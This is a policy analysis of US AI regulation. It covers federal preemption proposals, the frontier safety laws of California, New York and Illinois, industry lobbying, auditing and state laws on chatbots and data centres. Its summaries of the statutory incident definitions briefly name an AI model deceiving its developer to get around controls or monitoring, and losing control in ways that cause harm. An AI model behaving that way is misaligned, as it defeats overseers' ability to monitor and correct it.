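By 2026 most supporters of preemption in Congress accepted that they would have to offer some federal rules in return. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden many state laws on AI developers for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), but not laws that apply generally, such as those against fraud. DLA Piper (2026) thought the override could cover three state laws on frontier developers. Those laws are the main achievement of catastrophic-risk groups in the states.

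In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests advanced models.

For a group concerned with catastrophic risk, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident was better than state law in one way and worse in another. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the definition did not require anyone to have been hurt, so it could cover near misses. But it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid control or monitoring, which state laws include.

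Safety groups judged the two halves of the bargain differently. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the override. He told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought the override was so broad that it made the draft harmful overall. The consumer and child-safety groups whose state laws were at risk would have received few of the benefits.

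Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, and its sponsors still wanted uniform rules to avoid a patchwork. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

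After the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, the main proposals no longer included a ceiling. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three, none of which would override stronger state laws:

| Proposal | Main features |
|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
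| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

According to Transformer, all three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would give the government this power without setting binding federal safety standards. With a floor of this kind, safety groups could win in Congress without giving up state regulation. But companies would have less reason to support the bill, and the president, who has asked Congress for a ceiling, would have to sign it.

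### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption worry about small firms. If a company had to spend $20,000 on legal advice and product changes for each state's law, twenty different laws would cost it $400,000. That is a fifth of annual revenue for a start-up that brings in $2 million a year, but a trivial expense for a developer that brings in $10 billion. A patchwork of state laws could therefore protect the largest companies from competition, which few safety groups want.

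The number of bills adds to the cost, because firms have to track even those that fail. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and passed 145, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). Many of these laws would not affect a typical start-up. The cost argument is strongest for laws like Colorado's, which covered businesses that merely used AI to make decisions. It is weaker for frontier safety laws, which place their heaviest duties on developers with very large revenues.

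Expertise is a better reason for federal control of frontier models. A regulator needs scientists, expensive testing and sometimes classified information to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI and the national security agencies have these resources, and it would be wasteful for fifty states to try to hire the same few specialists. A state might also publish information that helps an attacker, or miss a danger that federal officials know about.

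Preemption's supporters also object to one state governing the others. If a developer changes its model everywhere to satisfy New York, people in Texas have to live with a rule they had no vote on. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) reports a similar complaint about New York's frontier law, that it would make the state a de facto national regulator. This is the same spillover that helps small safety groups. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks people should have a say in the rules that affect them, even if they like the rule.

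Bullock, who opposes broad preemption, accepts some of this. He writes that in an ideal world the federal government would be the main regulator of frontier AI development, since the market crosses state lines. He also grants that early rules can be hard to undo after a technology changes.

The usual reply to the case for a national rule is that Congress has not written one. A single standard would save firms money and make use of federal expertise, but the moratorium contained no standard and would have left nobody in charge of most AI-specific risks for up to ten years. For example, it would have freed Texans from the effects of New York's rules but given them no rules of their own.

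### How Congress treated earlier technologies

*When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, reviews precedents and finds that Congress has usually overridden state technology laws for one of three reasons: to stop conflicting rules from dividing a national industry, to restrain a state whose rule might spread, or to use federal expertise. Congress has seldom taken over regulation of an entire subject. The table combines the study's cases with details from Bullock's earlier article.

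| Subject | What states could no longer do | Federal policy in its place | What states kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, 1960s | Set their own limits | National limits | California could seek a waiver |
| Nuclear power | Regulate plant construction, operation and radiation safety | Federal licences and inspectors | Many other laws affecting the plants |
| Airlines, 1978 | Regulate rates, routes and services | Reliance on competition | Laws on lost luggage, airport zoning and other matters |
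| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Require different labels | Strict national labels | Power to enforce the national rules |
| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Require their own labels | A much weaker national label | Powers over other food matters |

The 1978 airline law comes closest to the AI moratorium because Congress reduced both federal and state regulation. But airlines were a familiar industry by then, and Congress overrode only a few kinds of state rule. Bullock points out that an equivalent moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing nearly every law about aeroplanes. The AI moratorium might also have been unconstitutional. Fu and Phillips-Robins cite a Supreme Court ruling that Congress cannot forbid states to legislate on a subject unless it also regulates the private parties involved.

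Safety groups benefited from two of these laws. Car makers opposed California's emission limits before the state adopted them, then argued that California was a special case that nobody else needed to follow. They asked for national standards only when other states, including New York and Pennsylvania, began considering their own rules. Food companies also sought uniform rules when many states began considering labelling bills, and Congress passed tough federal ones. In both cases, the threat of many different state laws made industry willing to accept regulation it had resisted. Barring states from regulating AI early on would remove that threat before safety groups could use it to bargain.

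Vermont's campaigners did much worse. In 2014 their state passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. It took effect in 2016, and less than a month later President Obama signed a law that replaced it with a far weaker national label. About half the states had considered similar rules, so industry had reason to fear that Vermont's would spread. The rule was also hard to defend because experts broadly agreed that the food posed no extra risk, whereas there is no such agreement that advanced AI is safe.

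In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought that AI did not yet meet the usual conditions for broad preemption. Most state laws dealt with particular uses, such as fake sexual images or political advertising, and no other state had followed Colorado. They thought the case for federal action was strongest for the development of large models, starting with national security and transparency.

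The case for a national frontier law has grown stronger since then, because several states now regulate the same few developers. There is less reason for a federal override of Colorado's law, which the state narrowed before one took place. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has usually acted after state laws multiply but before they become entrenched, and frontier regulation is roughly at that stage.

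Under Bullock's test, a federal law should override state laws only on the subjects it regulates. A federal law protecting whistleblowers at AI companies, for example, could displace state whistleblower laws but not state rules on self-driving cars. Under that approach, groups focused on catastrophic risk would have to win most of what they wanted in Washington, while unions, civil-rights groups and child-safety groups could continue to seek protections state by state.

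## AI: frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

While Congress was debating preemption, three large states passed very similar laws for developers of frontier models. California's came first, in September 2025. New York's governor signed a second that December, and Illinois added a third in July 2026. All three are milder than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

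### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The table compares SB 1047 with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) and Illinois's SB 315. New York has two columns because its legislature passed one text in June 2025 and replaced it with another in 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
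| Harm it aims to prevent | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
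| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year | No | In an early draft | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as one regulatory template. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only a few companies have reached. Smaller developers of such models have lighter duties. Under all three laws, only the state can sue a developer for breaking the safety rules, but people harmed by a model can still bring an ordinary lawsuit.

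The most important change was the removal of the ban on releasing models that were too dangerous. Under SB 1047 or the first RAISE text, the attorney general could have asked a court to decide whether a model met that description. The final laws require a developer to publish a plan, follow it and not mislead people about it, but the plan can allow a good deal of risk. SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Government Technology reports that some critics thought this would harm open-source models, because a developer cannot switch off a copy run by somebody else, although the bill exempted such copies. New York's sponsors avoided the dispute by leaving the requirement out.

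The fines shrank as well. For a developer that had spent $500 million on computing to train a model, SB 1047 would have allowed a $50 million fine for a first violation that caused serious harm. Illinois can seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, and even $3 million is less than three hours' revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists four kinds. Three require actual harm: a catastrophe on the scale shown in the table, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to an injury or death. A developer would not have to report stolen weights if nobody was hurt. The fourth kind is a model deceiving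 its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Catastrophic-risk groups therefore secured reporting of only one kind of near miss. A chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm would not normally count as an incident, nor would a model that helped someone break into a single hospital's network.

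The public will not see the reports, because Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law. From 2029, legislators and the governor will get an annual summary that does not identify the companies. Anyone may report an incident to the state, but officials are only required to review reports from developers.

Illinois and California also forbid their cities to regulate frontier models, as some states forbade cities to regulate smoking. New York's law does not address whether cities can regulate them.

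### Governors as a second venue

A group that wins in a state legislature still needs the governor's signature, and governors can decide without a public hearing. A company that has failed to persuade most of New York's 213 legislators may need to persuade only one official who worries about investment in the state. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a former Democratic strategist, called governors "incredibly important" in an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*. He said Newsom and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, were particularly sensitive to how a strict law might reduce their states' earnings from AI.

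AI companies lobbied over SB 1047 both while legislators were amending it and while Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign it. In 2024 Anthropic asked the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, for amendments and got several of them. Legislators dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Newsom gave several reasons for his veto, including that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings.

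Newsom then asked a panel of academics for advice. Their 2025 report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and independent assessment of AI companies, and Wiener based much of SB 53 on it. Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* calls SB 53 a more limited version of the vetoed bill. Newsom's objections had shaped SB 53 well before legislators voted on it. A summer draft still required annual audits from 2030, but the final text did not.

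OpenAI took its main request on SB 53 to the governor's office. In August 2025, a month before the final votes, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already promised to sign both. The proposal would have let a company satisfy a state law through an agreement it had helped negotiate.

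California granted something much narrower. A developer can meet some of its state duties by following a federal standard, but the state decides which standards are close enough to its own. New York and Illinois have similar clauses. Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires audits, and breaking that standard then counts as breaking the state law. These clauses spare companies duplicate reporting without letting Congress weaken the state's protections.

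The governor played a much more visible part in New York. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and for the next six months its fate depended on Hochul. One industry campaign group spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in the state, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. In December Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with the wording of SB 53, according to two people who had seen the edits, cited in Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. A source told Axios (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025) that the rewrite would remove the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and weaken the disclosure of catastrophic risks.

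The two sides reached an unusual bargain in December. Hochul signed the original bill, and legislators promised to pass her changes the following year (Ha, 2025, *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*). Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's, and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. They gave up the ban and the largest fines. Few people outside the talks could have affected these trades. A parent who had testified for the bill in the spring, for example, would have had no hearing to attend in December.

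Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that the original New York bill required audits. It attributes the removal of that requirement to industry opposition.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 unchanged on 6 July 2026, although he could have sent it back with specific changes. By then the two best-known developers supported the bill, so he had less reason to fear that it would drive them away.

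### The two Illinois bills

OpenAI and Anthropic began the year on opposite sides in Illinois. OpenAI testified for SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only to developers that published a safety plan and did not cause the disaster intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic said the bill provided a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

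The legal scholar Anat Lior told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities do not usually get such generous terms, because the law often holds them responsible whatever their state of mind. Proving that a developer intended a disaster would be very difficult.

Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which became SB 315. In May, after strong criticism of SB 3444, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support that bill's liability protection. Niedermeyer said some people had mistaken OpenAI's silence on the provision for approval. That explanation is hard to accept entirely, because the protection was the bill's most important feature and the sponsor had called the bill "an initiative of OpenAI". OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, including its annual audits.

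The final text took shape quickly. Senator Mary Edly-Allen used an existing bill for the new law and filed the first amendment on 11 May. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records three more. The Senate received and adopted the last one on 21 May and passed the bill 52 to 5 the same day. The House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. Groups had known the outline since February, but anyone who wanted to change the details had to read each new version and reach the sponsors within days or hours.

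Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that later amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from the Secure AI Project, a small nonprofit, as well as Anthropic, Republican senators and the state emergency management agency. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how a company could protect its secrets. Legislators also ruled out private lawsuits under the act and delayed the main duties by a year, so the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but safety plans and audits are not due until 2028.

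Child-safety groups did less well. SB 3261 would have required a child-protection plan and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. SB 315 contains neither provision. In Tennessee, by contrast, only the child-safety half of the bill survived.

Industry opposition continued after OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, lists NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress among the groups that fought it. TechNet also objected to the audits. Yet the law would fully apply to only a few of these associations' members.

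### Reverse federalism

Lehane calls OpenAI's state strategy "reverse federalism". Congress has not written a national standard for AI developers, and Lehane told Politico that the plan was to have big states pass laws that "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard." He said those states were going to regulate AI anyway, so OpenAI's concern was what kind of regulation they would choose.

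Laws in three states may be enough to change how AI developers operate nationwide. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports legislators' estimate that California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market. A developer would find it hard to give up all three. Unlike a detergent maker, it would also save almost nothing by producing a separate version for other states, because anyone in Texas can read a safety plan on a website and an auditor checks the company's practices as a whole.

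Lehane said the strategy was explicitly modelled on the technology industry's success with state privacy laws. Individuals cannot sue over violations of the frontier laws, as is the case with most of those privacy laws. But the privacy template was a weaker alternative to California's privacy law, whereas the frontier template began in California, and Illinois strengthened it by adding audits. Lehane also argued that relatively strong safety rules could help reverse growing public opposition to AI. That gives OpenAI a reason to accept some regulation, and a company selling personal data might not have the same reason.

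On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint asking Congress to put the main features of the three state laws into federal law and then override the states' own rules on the same risks. OpenAI also wants CAISI, the federal testing office, to evaluate the most capable models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that CAISI could not block a release under this plan, and that a company could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline.

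The institute also identifies a timing problem in its analysis. Congress could override state laws immediately, but there are no methods yet for measuring dangers such as loss of control, and no pool of certified assessors. If the override took effect in 2027 and the tests were not ready until 2029, developers would face neither state rules nor a working federal replacement for two years. A law could avoid this gap by keeping state rules in force until the federal system was operating.

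Anthropic published its own federal plan eight days later. It proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block a model that failed its tests or withdraw one already in use. None of the three state laws contains such a power.

By July Lehane was asking other states to stay close to the template. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane 2026) lists its essential elements as published safety plans and risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane warns against "policy creep" and says states should leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts, but encourages them to experiment with youth protection, electricity and AI education. If states follow this advice, child-safety and environmental groups can keep seeking new state laws, but catastrophic-risk groups would find it harder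 to add anything at the state level.

### How much OpenAI shaped the laws

Nathan Calvin, who leads state policy at the advocacy group Encode, says OpenAI consistently worked to weaken California's bills and succeeded in weakening New York's law, mainly by pressing Hochul to match California. Calvin is a direct opponent of the company, which subpoenaed him in 2025 over his work on SB 53. But Lehane gives a similar account from OpenAI's side, saying the company had particular success in shaping both states' laws through their governors.

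Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, called any such suggestion false and "a slap in the face" to the many people who had helped write the laws. Gallegos said the governor's AI decisions "are not engineered by any one stakeholder". Hochul's office did not reply to Politico.

Both have a reason to exaggerate. Lehane, like Amazon's lobbyists, benefits from looking powerful, and a governor benefits from looking independent. In its letter, OpenAI asked California for a much larger exemption than it received, and Newsom's panel had recommended some of what became law. This evidence fits Gallegos's account better than Lehane's, at least for SB 53.

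The evidence of company influence is stronger in New York, where Hochul tried to replace the legislature's text with California's wording, which OpenAI wanted states to share. But Hochul had other reasons to prefer that wording. President Trump signed the order threatening state AI laws that same week, and Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) notes that the administration could have challenged RAISE under it. Hochul was also facing re-election and might have wanted to avoid antagonizing an AI industry that was spending heavily on campaigns.

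Calvin acknowledges that Illinois does not fit the simplest version of his criticism. He had expected OpenAI to ask for a copy of the California and New York laws without audits, and was pleasantly surprised when it backed audits. He thought the company's earlier lobbying had been "extremely reactive and haphazard" and that its approach in Illinois looked like a deliberate reset.

The reset may have been sincere, but it required little of OpenAI. SB 3444 had become an embarrassment and had little chance of passing. Outside audits would cost OpenAI very little relative to its revenue, and its main rivals would have to pay for them too. The June blueprint, in which OpenAI asks for both audits and an override, is better evidence of what the company wants. OpenAI would not have asked for audits if it cared only about avoiding regulation, or for an override if it wanted states to remain free to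 add protections.

Safety groups had also learned to use the template. Because two other states already had frontier laws, the Secure AI Project did not have to persuade Illinois legislators that one was workable and could concentrate on the audits. In New York, Hochul had used the same template as a respectable replacement for a stronger bill. Matching laws make it easier to pass a bill as strong as the existing ones but harder to justify going further, so their effect depends on how ambitious the state would otherwise have been.

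### Passing the checking to private auditors

Illinois has delegated part of its law to auditing firms, which are not accountable to voters. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read them on company premises.

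The audit report must describe any material departure from the act's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The act also entitles the attorney general and the emergency management agency to only a redacted version, so a private auditor may know more about a company's compliance than the officials who enforce the law.

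Nobody accredits the auditors. The act requires them to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but frontier safety has no equivalent of the detailed rules that accountants use. Ninia Linero of TechNet told legislators that Illinois would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting companies could do the work. NYU's center adds that the 2028 start gives auditors time to prepare, and that a legal duty to hire them may create the profession.

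Developers largely set the criteria for their own audits. An auditor checks whether a company has met the act's requirements, chiefly that it follow its own plan. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for two weeks to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company stops after one week, the auditor has to report it. A second company that promises only "appropriate testing" may pass after testing for a day. NYU's center found that some existing plans use phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could find a company to have broken.

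Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, acknowledges this limit. He told Dougherty that a developer could do everything in its plan and still release something dangerous. The project would next like outside experts to evaluate the models themselves, including whether they are ready for release.

Auditors also have few potential clients. If there are about five frontier developers, an auditor that offends one may lose a fifth of its potential market. Despite the ban on paying by results, a developer can still hire a more lenient firm the following year. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that with so few companies to assess, a government team might be faster and more independent, although a state would have to find and pay the experts.

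### Dean Ball's proposal and California's SB 813

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) argues for giving private bodies a larger role, starting from the premise that AI changes quickly. Laws that define a frontier model by computing power can soon cover ordinary products and miss new techniques. Several thresholds, for example, did not capture the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Illinois partly addresses this problem by counting that later training towards its threshold. Ball would regulate the company as a whole, including its research practices and the models it uses internally.

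Ball doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. Under the proposal, the government would authorise and supervise several private bodies that set standards and certify developers. The bodies would compete on cost, technical methods and ways of checking compliance, so one body's poor approach would not bind every developer. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort lawsuits, in which injured people seek compensation, when a customer had misused their model.

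This might produce better technical rules than a legislature could write, and a developer worried about large lawsuits would have a strong reason to accept them. But bodies that compete for developers' business may compete to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, which would depend on a government supervisor with enough expertise to notice slipping standards.

The protection from lawsuits would also shift decisions from one venue to another. A family can now sue a developer with a lawyer who is paid only if the family wins, and a jury may decide whether the company was careless. Under Ball's system, a private body on which the family had no seat would largely have settled the question of adequate care beforehand. Catastrophic-risk groups with technical staff might be able to help write that body's standards, but most victims' groups could not.

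Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI and was the source of a similar California bill, SB 813. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025, and its original version would have let the state authorise private certifiers. The law firm Pillsbury advised developers that certification might give them a defence in court.

Legislators changed SB 813 considerably over the next year and a half. By January 2026 the bill would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). A state body would then have helped set the criteria, instead of leaving them to developers or certifiers. On 24 August legislators removed the commission and the instructions to write minimum and advanced safety standards, and clarified that no developer had to hire a verifier. BSA, a software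 trade association, welcomed these changes but still thought a state system was premature.

Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. It sets up a voluntary system under the state's Government Operations Agency, which will approve verifiers and can remove them. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify safety standards, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The senator's summary of the law doesn't mention protection from lawsuits.

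CIO Dive reports that on the same day Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their independence, transparency and integrity. California will therefore vet auditors, although SB 53 does not require frontier developers to hire one. Illinois does require developers to hire auditors, but it does not vet them. An Illinois developer could choose a firm that California has approved, and Illinois officials could recommend this in guidance, but the Illinois act does not require it.

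The content of a future audit standard will depend partly on who joins California's working groups. Fathom and the large developers can send people more easily than a tenants' group worried about automated screening can.

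## AI: which concerns state legislatures take up, and who lobbies for them

Very few of the AI laws that American states have passed concern frontier models. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws that states had enacted that year by 1 July. Illinois was then the only state about to add a full frontier law. Data centres' electricity use and chatbots that befriend teenagers had each led to many more laws.

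### What states have passed

The totals depend on which laws each source counts as AI laws. For 2025, Brennen's centre at New York University counted 159. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 144, including 27 that imposed no requirements, such as laws setting up a committee to study AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counted 20, because it left out bills unlikely to create duties for private companies.

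Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, examined 276 laws from 2023 to 2025 for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. The table lists these alongside Brennen's account of early 2026, which is the source of all the data-centre figures.

| Concern | 2023 to 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's own use of AI | The largest group of rules on using AI | Not counted separately |
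| Deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people) | 82 laws in 38 states | Both parties continued to pass laws on fake sexual images |
| Automated decisions, including discrimination | 24 laws in 13 states | At least six laws on health insurers; Colorado narrowed its broad law |
| Chatbots | 10 laws in 8 states | 14 laws on companion chatbots |
| Frontier risk | Laws in California and New York | Illinois passed a bill; Connecticut protected whistleblowers |
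| Data centres | 37 laws in 2025 alone, mostly tax incentives | 28 laws, many giving states more control |

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) found that 110 of the 136 AI laws states had passed by late November, or 81%, placed no requirements on private businesses that develop or use AI. Sixty-five of the 136 dealt with deepfakes, and nearly all of those target the person who makes or shares the fake. A student who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate may be breaking the law, but the company that supplied the app usually has no new duty to prevent it. Texas went a little further by requiring apps and websites to remove a sexual deepfake within 72 hours of a reasonable request.

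MultiState classifies 16 of the other 26 laws as rules for businesses that use AI and 10 as rules for developers. By that grouping, more than nine in ten of the year's laws placed no duty on developers. The 10 developer laws include California's SB 53, but also an Oregon law that bars the use of the title "nurse" for software.

Hayden finds a similar pattern over a longer period. Only 33 of the 276 laws regulate developers or businesses that use AI, and those 33 come from 12 states. Hayden uses this to answer David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had complained of fifty states "going in fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 bills. Most of those bills will never become law. Hayden would accept a narrow federal override that let states keep stronger protections for children and consumers.

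By 1 July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, down from 39 a year earlier. The president's executive order may have discouraged some states, but the legislative calendar explains part of the drop. Texas, Nevada, Montana and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, as Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues note in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session.

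Whether the states that had passed nothing also had more federal broadband money at stake depends on how California is counted. In July, California was still among them, and they averaged $921 million, compared with $742 million for the states that had passed laws. That is what one would expect if the threat to withhold the money had worked. But California passed several AI laws later in the year, and moving it to the other group reverses the difference, with averages of $874 million for the states that passed laws and $780 million for those that did not.

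### Which groups gained

Child-safety groups have probably gained the most. Only California and New York passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. In the first half of 2026, legislators introduced more than 100 such bills and passed 14. Republicans controlled the governorship and both chambers in eight of the states that passed them, and Democrats in six. Most of the laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human, along with measures to deal with self-harm and with sexual content involving minors. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, singles out a Georgia bill in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* for covering chatbots built into other platforms.

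Fourteen of more than 100 chatbot bills became law, which is close to the usual success rate for AI bills (about 12% in 2025). The number of chatbot laws grew mainly because so many legislators sponsored chatbot bills.

People worried about data centres also got laws passed. For about 15 years, state laws on data centres had done little except give the industry tax breaks. In 2026 Oklahoma required electric companies to design rates that make very large customers pay the costs they cause, so that households don't have to. Idaho limited where data centres can buy water for cooling, and Washington State ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment. Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on new data centres, but the governor vetoed it.

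Consumer groups won narrower rules for particular industries. Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington restricted how health insurers use AI, and Nebraska and Connecticut acted on software that changes prices automatically.

Civil-rights groups lost most of what they sought. Legislators introduced dozens of broad bills against discrimination by automated systems in 2025, and all of them failed. Virginia's came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* that legislators returned with more targeted bills after governors rejected the broad ones as too hard on the industry. An Illinois law, for example, bars employers that use predictive software from treating an applicant's postcode as a substitute for race. It does not cover landlords or banks that use similar software.

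States have mostly responded to concerns about jobs by spending money. Maryland paid for a training academy for AI manufacturing workers in Baltimore, and Washington paid for programmes that teach workers new skills. These budgets offer little to a union that wants limits on replacing workers with AI.

The very small number of laws that catastrophic-risk groups have won understates their success. These groups worry about so few developers that one frontier AI law in a large state applies to nearly all of them. A deepfake law mostly affects people in the state that passed it, so child-safety groups need laws in many states.

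### Moving a bill to a friendlier subject

Child-safety and civil-rights groups lobbied the same legislatures, so the choice of venue cannot explain why their results differed so much. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, offer an explanation based on the subject of each bill. Political scientists call a policy area such as insurance or policing a subsystem once it has acquired its own interest groups, favoured solutions and party loyalties. An AI bill often fits several subsystems, and "subsystem shopping" means attaching it to the one whose politics favour it most.

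In December 2021, researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also studied the hearings, debates and votes behind four measures that states adopted between 2019 and 2022. They examined four factors that might make legislators vote by party: how supporters defined the problem, what the law would require, who took part, and which subsystem the bill belonged to.

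The survey found broad agreement between the parties on general questions. Sixty-five per cent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. Seventy-three per cent, including 70% of Republicans, considered its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed on more specific questions. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Half of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits.

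Idaho's 2019 law shows how a sponsor can avoid such a division. It covers software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Representative Chaney, a Republican, first proposed requiring the software to be free of bias. Opponents denied that it was biased or said that the existing bail system was worse. Chaney then argued that people should at least be able to see how the software worked. The bill passed unanimously after the bias requirement was removed.

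The AI regulation's best-organised supporter was the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail and lose business when courts release more people without bail. An industry threatened by AI therefore did much of the drafting and lobbying for the regulation. AI voice cloning similarly threatens the music business, and in 2024 Tennessee gave people a legal right in their own voice.

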